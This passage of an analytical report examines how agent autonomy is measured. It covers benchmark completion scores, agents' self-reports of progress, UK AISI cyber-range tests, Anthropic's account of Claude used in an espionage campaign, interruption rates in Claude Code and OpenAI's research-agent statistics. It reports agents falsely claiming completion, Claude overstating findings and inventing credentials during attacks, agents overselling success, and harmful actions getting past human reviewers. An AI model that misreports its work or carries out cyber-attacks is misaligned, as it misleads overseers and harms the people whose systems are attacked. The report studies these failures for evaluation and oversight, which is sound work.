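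The OSWorld 2.0 results are less favourable to this argument. GPT-5.5's partial score was slightly higher than Opus 4.7's, but it finished only 13.0% of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 finished 18.2%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the Opus models' real advantage is in turning progress into finished tasks. Strong agents may all pass the easier checkpoints and differ mainly in how many tasks they finish.

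The evidence that Opus 4.7 completes more tasks than GPT-5.5 is weak, though. Opus 4.7 finished only about six more of the 108 tasks. If the tasks were a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's completion rate would run from about 8% to 21%, which includes Opus 4.7's rate.

Partial credit is more informative further down the table. Sonnet 4.6 finished only four more tasks than MiniMax M3, a difference that could easily be luck, but its partial score was almost twice as high. Partial credit is therefore more useful for ranking models when they finish almost nothing, and strict completion becomes more useful as they finish more tasks.

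Publishers of results differ in which score they feature. Epoch AI, a research group, charts strict completion for OSWorld 2.0 and keeps the partial score in its data. Steel.dev ranks models by partial score because completion rates are low and separate the models less well. This reason is weaker now that one model has finished 44% of the tasks. In June, none finished more than 21%.

When models are ranked on a benchmark, the grader can list exactly which checkpoints an agent failed. A user deciding whether to hand over a task normally won't have such a list, and will have to check the work or rely on the agent's own report.

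### Agents' reports of their own progress

An agent's report of its progress can be wrong even when the work is going well. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested this in a simulated customer service job for a phone company. They told each agent to end every message to the customer with one of four labels, to show whether it still needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. They worked out the correct label from the state of the simulated system.

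GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labeled the stage of the task correctly more than 90% of the time before they acted and almost 90% of the time after the task was complete, but only 6% to 12% of the time in the middle. Among the five models that did worst in the middle, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels named an earlier stage and so understated how much the agent had done. The other wrong labels marked the task as complete too soon.

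Newer models instead mistake finished tasks for ones at an earlier stage. GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task, once some extra formatting around its labels was ignored, but only 48% of the time after the task was complete. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also much less accurate at the end than in the middle. Some of these errors may come from a reasonable reading of "completed", because in some tasks the correct last step is to transfer the customer to a person, which leaves the customer's problem unsolved.

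An agent can also claim to have finished more often without making more progress. In a separate test with scripted tasks, the researchers removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The test made both changes at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

These reports gave a stage, and a percentage is presumably harder to get right. If a company calculates the share its agents complete alone from the agents' own reports, the figure could be too low mid-task and too high when an agent stops early. Wang and colleagues recommend checking the reports against an independent record of the task wherever one exists. In one of their phone company runs, the customer needed a connection of at least 200 megabits per second, but the agent declared the job done at 27.5. A speed test would have revealed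 the error.

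## Share of steps completed in cyber-attack evaluations

An employer choosing an agent for office work mainly wants to know whether it finishes the task, but a government worried about AI hacking wants to know how close models are to completing an attack before any of them can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, therefore counts how many steps of a simulated attack on a computer network a model completes. Until April 2026, every model would have scored zero on its main simulation under pass-or-fail grading.

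AISI began testing cyber abilities in 2023 with questions in a chat, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these challenges were too simple and unrealistic to evaluate advanced models, and poorly represented defenders' monitoring. They also test skills one at a time. The security company Irregular found the same weakness in single-task tests. Its *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors.

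### The Last Ones

AISI then built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The best known, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder. The agent starts with no passwords and has to reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them all. Each step counts equally, however long it would take the expert.

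In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, or 69%. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

Most of that six-step difference comes from the three runs Mythos Preview finished. If each of those counts as 32 steps, its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18, only two more than the average for the older Opus 4.6.

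GPT-5.5 soon finished the range too, in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI published further results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The confidence intervals in the table assume that the runs were independent.

| Model and date of report | Runs finished | 95% confidence interval for the completion rate |
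|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, April | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Ten runs are enough to show that a complete attack had become possible, which is what a government most needs to know, but they are too few to rank these models by completion rate.

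The step count gave some warning, since Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, already averaged 16 steps, half of the attack. But no one could have told from that average that the first complete attack would come only two months later.

### Larger token budgets

The number of steps a model completes also depends on how long AISI lets it work. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, and expected the model to do better with more tokens.

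*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looked at five models on The Last Ones and found that three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, levelled off, probably because it could get no further. The newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, though below 32 steps.

McFadyen and colleagues count a model as "still improving" if it gains at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens, estimated from the last doubling of the budget. This threshold is low, since on a 32-step range a model meets it if the average number of steps it completes rises by about a tenth of a step between 50 and 100 million tokens.

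A tight token limit can hide much of what a model can do, though. AISI also runs a set of shorter tasks with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens, so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours in every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. Attackers who can afford more tokens have no reason to keep to the limit, and AISI acknowledges that it understates what models can do.

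### Where the runs stopped

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure didn't show how well it could attack the industrial part. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 runs.

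Agents face similar obstacles in other ranges. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), they overlooked less visible parts of their targets and struggled with the long series of actions that follows a break-in. Their results also varied widely from run to run.

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) presents a way to tell whether an agent failed because it lacked an ability or because it never reached the point where the ability mattered. To test whether an agent could retain what it had learned, the main experiment required it to find a piece of information on a small simulated network, carry out a fixed number of other actions, and then use the information.

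Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash finished only 5 of 15 runs. In nine of its ten failures, it never found the information it needed to remember, so those runs don't measure its memory. It finished five of the six runs in which it did find the information.

Shao and colleagues suspected that the model was confusing different kinds of network service, so they tested a short hint. In each of 87 pairs of runs, one run got the hint and the other got an equally long message with no useful content. With the hint, the share of runs in which the model found the information rose from 66% to 95%, and the share it finished rose from 64% to 94%.

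They then repeated the experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the hint made it worse at finding the information. With the useless message, the newer model found the information in 90 of 91 runs but finished only 40 of them, or 44%. It found the information far more often than the older model but finished less often. The experiment doesn't show why. The limit of 1,024 tokens per reply, which the researchers kept the same for both models, may have kept the newer one from finishing.

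These are small artificial tasks, so the percentages don't carry over to real networks. But the difference between the steps a model completes alone and the steps it is capable of still matters for judging danger. If a model always stops at step 9 of 32, it scores 28%, but the evaluator has no evidence about how it would do on steps 10 to 32. If a person or a better model got it past that point, it might complete nearly all the remaining steps.

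### Zero Energy

By late 2026 AISI had a much harder range, "Zero Energy", built with the security company SpecterOps to imitate a firm that does sensitive commercial research. The Last Ones was weakly defended, but Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. The agent's goal is to gain administrative control of the research systems. Without a planted route there is no obvious list of steps to count, so the natural result to report is whether the agent achieved this goal.

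On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run on the Zero Energy cyber range. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that its true success rate on the range is at least 78%. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

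The result has limits. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no human or AI responding to the attack. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. A configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the range's security, still treated the result as a change in risk for every organisation.

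### Anthropic's 80% to 90%

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the best-known percentage for a real attack. Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations in September 2025 and had got into a handful of them. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the "tactical work" independently.

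People chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude. During an attack, they decided whether to move from exploring a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

Anthropic based the percentage on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but didn't publish a formula or define a unit of tactical work. It also put human effort at 10% to 20% of the total, but that looks like the first percentage subtracted from 100%, not a separate check. It's also unclear what the percentage is a share of. In the full report, it's a share of tactical work, which seems to exclude choosing targets and building the software. In the post, it's a share of "the campaign", which would include both.

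The details that Anthropic did publish allow several other percentages:

| What one counts | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Requests and critical decisions, added together | more than 99% |
| Time, in Anthropic's two worked examples | about 95% |
| Critical decisions | 0% |

In one worked example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving its work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. The 95% figure is calculated from the midpoint of each range. None of these shares falls between 80% and 90%, so Anthropic must have counted something else or included other human work. It could presumably see what the operators sent to Claude, but would have had to guess how long they spent on work done elsewhere.

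PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that security critics were sceptical. Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Claims "90% Autonomous" AI Hacking Campaign* summarises one objection, that hackers seemed to be getting far better results from AI than anyone else who used it.

By Anthropic's own account, most of the attempted break-ins failed. Claude often overstated what it had found, and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic concluded that the attackers had to check all of Claude's results carefully, and that this remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That is hard to reconcile with a comment by Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence. According to The Decoder, he described attacks that ran with essentially the click of a button and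 little human interaction afterwards.

Any time Claude spent on false findings would also count towards the AI's share. The critics were right that the figure can't be checked. But the campaign would still be alarming if the AI's share were well below 80%, because a few people attacked about 30 organisations and got into several.

### When a high share overstates the danger

A model that does most of an attack alone may still be harmless without help if it can't do the rest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an example from September 2026. On Irregular's separate challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in simulated network attacks and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% in evading detection.

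Those three scores average 84%, seven points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's average of 77%, which came from scores of 94%, 85% and 51%. Almost none of the gain came from evasion, which might decide whether an attack succeeds against a network with alert defenders. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it did not see the model succeed against fully hardened targets.

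The Last Ones has no active defenders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A model could therefore complete all 32 steps in a way that a competent security team would have stopped at the third. AISI acknowledged this limitation in April, when it wrote that it couldn't say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy is closer to a defended system, but it also had nobody there to respond.

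### When a low share understates it

The share of steps completed understates an agent's capability when a person can easily supply what the agent lacks. Suppose two agents attempt a 32-step attack. One completes 31 steps (97%), but the last would take a rare specialist eight hours. The other completes 24 (75%), but a moderately skilled operator can get it past each of the remaining eight in five minutes. A criminal without the specialist can't complete the attack with the first agent, but can with the second if an operator helps for 40 minutes.

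The 2025 espionage campaign resembled the second case. A test that allowed no human help would have counted each of Claude's stops for approval as a failure, though approval took only a few minutes. Gemini 2.5 Flash likewise needed only a short hint to finish most of its runs.

The help may also come from another AI model. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, saw one model use the progress a different model had already made in a system, which saved it time and money. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also points out that an agent can now write and run scripts for people who couldn't have done so themselves.

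Attackers can also tolerate more failures than employers can. A 30% success rate would be poor for an employee, but an attacker who used an agent with that rate on ten similar networks would have a 97% chance of at least one success, assuming the outcomes were independent.

Evaluators know less about people and AI working together than about AI alone. AISI noted that a person steering the agent could have improved the Zero Energy results, but it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, Zorz reported. Rules for developers can also overlook what a model can do with human help. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August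 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level. A model that needed ten minutes of an operator's time in each attack could fall short of both conditions and still be almost as dangerous.

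## How often people interrupt Claude Code

Claude Code lets Anthropic observe people and an agent working together on ordinary jobs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how long Claude works before it stops, how often people interrupt it, and how often it stops to ask them something.

A Claude Code user types a request, and Claude works on it by reading files, editing code and running commands. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. At the time of the study, Claude needed permission for each action by default, but users could switch on automatic approval.

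Anthropic also examined 998,481 single actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. These cover more kinds of work than Claude Code does, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which actions belonged to the same job. To protect customers' privacy, its researchers had Claude classify the data, for example by how complex a task was and why a person had interrupted, instead of reading it themselves. Anthropic checked some of the classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it labeled an action as involving nobody, but sometimes wrong when it labeled one as involving a person.

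### What Anthropic found

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew much longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks it partly reflects users' growing trust and ambition. Turn length has the same weakness as the share of time a robot works alone, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn.

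People with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and people with about 750 did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

These figures don't follow the same people over time. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

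Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). But 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. Many interruptions therefore don't mean Claude made a mistake.

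To judge the risk posed by the other companies' agents, Anthropic had Claude score each action from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. The vast majority were low-risk. The riskiest group that Anthropic lists, planting code to steal access keys, averaged 6.0, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest groups were security tests. About 73% of actions appeared to involve a person in some way, but that figure is probably too high because Claude tends to overestimate human involvement.

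Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible, but a job contains many actions. If irreversible actions were scattered at random, a job of 40 actions would have a 27% chance of including at least one. In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so most jobs would have none and some would have several.

### Four reasons the rate can fall

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. People intervene only when there is a reason to and they notice it, so the rate depends on both Claude and the person overseeing it. The drop of about 40% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Claude needed that much less help.

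Suppose an agent runs 1,000 sessions and makes one error in each of 100 of them. Its user notices half of the errors and steps in each time. Later, the number of interventions falls from 50 to 25. Any of four changes could have caused this.

| What changed | Sessions with an error | Interventions | Errors nobody caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| The agent improved | 50 | 25 | 25 |
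| The tasks got easier | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| The user looked less carefully | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| The errors became harder to see | 100 | 25 | 75 |

The last four rows have the same intervention rate, but three times as many errors get through in the bottom two as in the two above them.

People look less carefully at permission requests as a session goes on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Developers working on their own code might do better, since the testers had nothing of their own at stake. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval.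 But the decline within sessions is hard to explain by any change in the agent.

Errors can also be hard to see, even for people looking for them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short Python tasks and a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults were silent, meaning the code still passed the checks supplied with the task. In one task, for example, the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. The participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

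In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the required one, but these extra checks were often too general to expose the fault. In five cases, a participant produced evidence of the fault and didn't recognise it. If an agent stops making errors that crash a program but still makes silent ones, its intervention rate could therefore fall much further than its error rate.

The mix of tasks changes too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. Tasks may have become harder overall, in which case a constant intervention rate would hide an improvement in the agent.

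The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions probably reflects some improvement, because Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, and inattention alone wouldn't raise that rate. But Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and it could have missed some of the same silent errors as the staff.

Later falls in how often people interrupt may be harder to interpret. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Someone with that much to read will probably intervene less in each session whether or not the agent improves.

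### Auditing sessions nobody interrupted

The most direct way to find out what people missed is to check the work in a random sample of the sessions they didn't interrupt. In the example above, an audit of 300 such sessions would find about 8 with an error if the agent had improved or the tasks had become easier, and about 23 if the user was looking less carefully or the errors had become harder to see.

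The audit can't separate the causes within each pair. Researchers can run the old and new agents on the same tasks to find out whether the agent improved or the tasks got easier. They can also plant the same known error at intervals, as in the study of permission requests, to find out whether people are looking less carefully. If people catch the planted error as often as before but miss more of the agent's real errors, those errors have probably become harder to see.

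An auditor may also miss a silent fault. Later outcomes, such as whether the code breaks, someone reverses the change, or a security scan finds a flaw, can help reveal these faults.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) could check some of these outcomes in *SWE-chat* because they collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. They linked each session to the code the developer finally saved to the project. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines where an agent had written more than 99% of this code, compared with 0.15 where people and agents had both written some. People objected to the agent's work about equally often in both kinds of session, so the intervention rate did not reflect this threefold difference in security flaws, though the projects may also have differed in other ways.

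Other outcomes are harder to interpret. Developers kept 65% of the lines an agent wrote in sessions where it wrote nearly all the code, compared with 56% in sessions where they and the agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher share could reflect better code or less scrutiny. They also cite an audit of the same sessions by Transluce, an AI research group, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions. A user who believes such a claim has no reason to intervene.

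The sample may favour sessions that went well. *AgentLogs* (2026) points out that developers had to install a logging tool and save its records with their code, so work they abandoned is more likely to be missing. *AgentLogs* instead collects public logs, which include each action and its result, from agents that run on GitHub, the code-hosting site.

Anthropic audited some Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions where people approved the actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% where an automatic check approved them. These percentages don't apply to ordinary use because the sessions had been flagged, but they do show that harmful actions got past people whose review was supposed to stop them.

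Outside researchers might be able to run a broader audit. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups, including METR, designed their own studies of Claude usage. Claude read a sample of conversations for Anthropic and answered the researchers' fixed questions about each one, and the groups received only aggregate results. An audit done this way would still depend on Claude to recognise errors.

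### Do more interruptions mean better oversight?

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns as a change in how people supervise. New users who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude run and interrupt when something goes wrong. On this view, a higher interruption rate alongside more automatic approval can be a good sign, because it suggests that users are actively monitoring Claude.

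This is plausible, and a good reason not to count every interruption against the agent. A self-driving car likewise looks worse with a cautious test driver, though it is no less safe. But there are other explanations for the rise. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Their turns may also be longer. In Anthropic's later study, each prompt led to about 5 actions when the user was a novice at the task and about 12 when the user was an expert. If new and experienced Claude Code users differed by the same amount, interruptions would fall from 1 per 100 actions to 0.75, even though the share of turns interrupted rose from 5% to 9%.

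Other evidence suggests that active monitoring is uncommon. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents in real time and mostly reviewed the results afterwards. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, better Python programmers were better at catching silent faults, but people with more experience of agents were not.

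The interruption rate also doesn't capture careful oversight that leaves the agent running. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who fixed a silent fault spent 62% of their time on the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed one. They may have spent that time reading or thinking. In Claude Code sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that people interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the work, rejecting it or reporting a failure. Counting both gives an intervention rate of 50%, about eleven times the rate of interruptions alone.

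To show that a rise in interruptions reflects better oversight, researchers would need to know whether people interrupt the turns where Claude makes errors. If experienced users catch a larger fraction of those errors, an audit should find fewer errors in the turns they leave alone than in the turns less experienced users leave alone, on work of similar difficulty.

### The model, the user and the product

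Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice. Claude can stop to ask questions, users decide how closely to supervise it, and the product determines which actions need approval. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent designed to consult its user at every step would have a high intervention rate.

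The design of Claude Code affects how often users step in. Users approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default on several subscription plans, with a check that blocks risky actions. Since then, a rise in automatic approval on those subscriptions is no longer a sign that users trust Claude more.

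Anthropic used its results to argue that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compared the 99.9th percentile turn length, about 42 minutes, with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but acknowledged that the two aren't directly comparable because METR's figure is based on how long tasks take humans.

Anthropic states other limits of the study. It covers one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026, and its session data come from a product that people use overwhelmingly for software. Software is easy to test, so people may supervise agents differently in law or medicine, where checking the work can take as much expertise as doing it. Among the other companies' agents, the study overrepresents those that take many actions per job, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a person reviewed the work later.

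An intervention rate is more useful for comparing agents when the same kinds of people use them on the same kinds of tasks. *Wink* (2026) came close to this in a live test of a system that detects when a coding agent is going wrong and sends it a correction. Engineers intervened significantly less often in sessions with the system than in sessions without it. The agent's tool calls also failed less often, which is evidence of improvement that doesn't depend on whether anyone was watching. A company that compares this month's interventions with last year's has no such control group, and the same problem affects the interventions OpenAI counts in its own research sessions.

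## Research tasks finished without help at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supported the announcement with data on how the company's research staff use coding agents. In November OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*.

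The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents finished without help an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

The share of research tasks that agents finished without help at OpenAI gives no credit for unfinished tasks. But it covers only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, and it depends on how OpenAI decided that an agent had finished.

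### How OpenAI counted

Researchers' everyday requests don't come with a test that a computer can run. OpenAI instead used an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to examine records of past sessions and label each one a success, a failure or uncertain. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, excluded uncertain outcomes, and left out chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI counted anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

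Excluding uncertain outcomes could change the result substantially. Suppose the classifier marked a fifth of the two-to-four-hour tasks as uncertain. If all of those were failures, the true rate would be 37% instead of 46%, and if all were successes, it would be 57%. The uncertain tasks probably also differ from the rest, because confirming that a program runs is easy, but finding out whether an analysis reached the right conclusion can take weeks. The 46% therefore probably describes easily checked work better than research in general.

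The human times are also estimates. If they were double the true times, the 46% would apply to tasks that take people one to two hours.

The September report counted tasks as successes even if people had helped with them. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If the same was true in March, and the 13% for that month counts only unaided successes, then more than 26% of the tasks succeeded in total. A reader who compared the two reports without noticing this difference could be wrong by a factor of two. As with Claude Code, an intervention doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake.

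### Monitoring runs and serving models

Success rates varied widely around the 46% average, depending on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A researcher who relied on the average would underestimate how well an agent can watch a training run overnight and overestimate how well it can write complex inference code.

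With a spread that wide, the average can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers delegate only these two kinds of work, and agents always succeed at 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the others. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the average rises from 35.8% to 57.4%. That gain of about 22 percentage points is almost as large as the actual gain of 23 points between March and October.

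OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed. Its September report used a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to sort the text agents produced into categories of research work. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were doing notably more technical help and more monitoring of runs, which is the work they do best. This change may have raised the average, but researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks over the same period, which would tend to lower it.

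OpenAI could separate the two effects by applying October's success rates to March's mix of tasks. In the example, that would give 36% in both months and show that the agents hadn't changed. Better choices about what to delegate still help the researchers, who waste less time on hopeless attempts, but they aren't evidence of a more capable agent.

Some of the improvement is probably real. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. These changes, which don't depend on how the classifier labeled the sessions, suggest that agents were solving problems that used to need a colleague.

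The 46% also leaves out most of the work of deciding what to research. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of the agents' output in the September data, and people still set priorities and chose which results to pursue.

### Agent workdays and Amdahl's law

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, spread over many agents at once. The Rundown AI reported that the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day by October.

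Running time measures how much agents are used, so it doesn't show that research was going three or six times as fast. An agent that spends six hours on a wrong approach adds as much running time as one that spends six hours solving the problem, and four agents trying to fix the same bug add four times as much as one. Running time can also understate how fast research is going, because agents often work faster than people.

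Even if agents really worked 3.1 times as fast as people, research as a whole would speed up by less, because people still do part of it. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 in a discussion of parallel computers, gives the size of the effect. Let a project take 1 unit of time, and let p be the fraction of that time spent on work that agents can speed up. If they make that work s times as fast, it takes p/s instead of p. The rest still takes 1 − p, so the new total is (1 − p) + p/s. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

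speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and agents do 50 hours' worth of it ten times as fast. That half now takes 5 hours and the other half still takes 50, so the whole project takes 55 hours and finishes about 1.8 times as fast.

| Fraction of the time that agents speed up | Speed-up if that work goes 3.1 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
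| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.8 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 3.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

Agents that were 3.1 times as fast as people would triple the pace of research only if they could do about 98% of it.

The 46% is a share of delegated tasks, not of research time, so it is not p. If delegated tasks make up half of researchers' working time and agents finish 46% of that work unaided, p is 23%. Research would then go at most 1.3 times as fast, even if the agents were instant and nobody had to check their results. At March's completion rate of 23%, p would have been 11.5% and the limit 1.13. Tasks that agents finish with some help would raise both limits, and time spent checking and repairing would lower the actual speed-up.

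OpenAI similarly predicts in its September report that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and "become the important bottlenecks to future progress". By the formula, when agents do 80% of a 100-hour project ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours, and people's share of the time rises from 20% to 71%. OpenAI adds that computing power is another limit, and that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its measures of agent use.

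Academic science may have the same problem. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Help concentrated in these two activities may do little to speed up discovery if other essential work remains slow.

The main weakness of Amdahl's law here is that it assumes the project stays the same. Researchers with agents may also attempt work they would otherwise have skipped. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone.

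OpenAI's staff seem to value the agents much less than their running time suggests. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60% of a team with agents produces as much as the whole team without them, agents raise each person's output by about two thirds. This is only a rough guide, because the question was hypothetical and a team's output rarely grows in proportion to its size.

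### The weakest step

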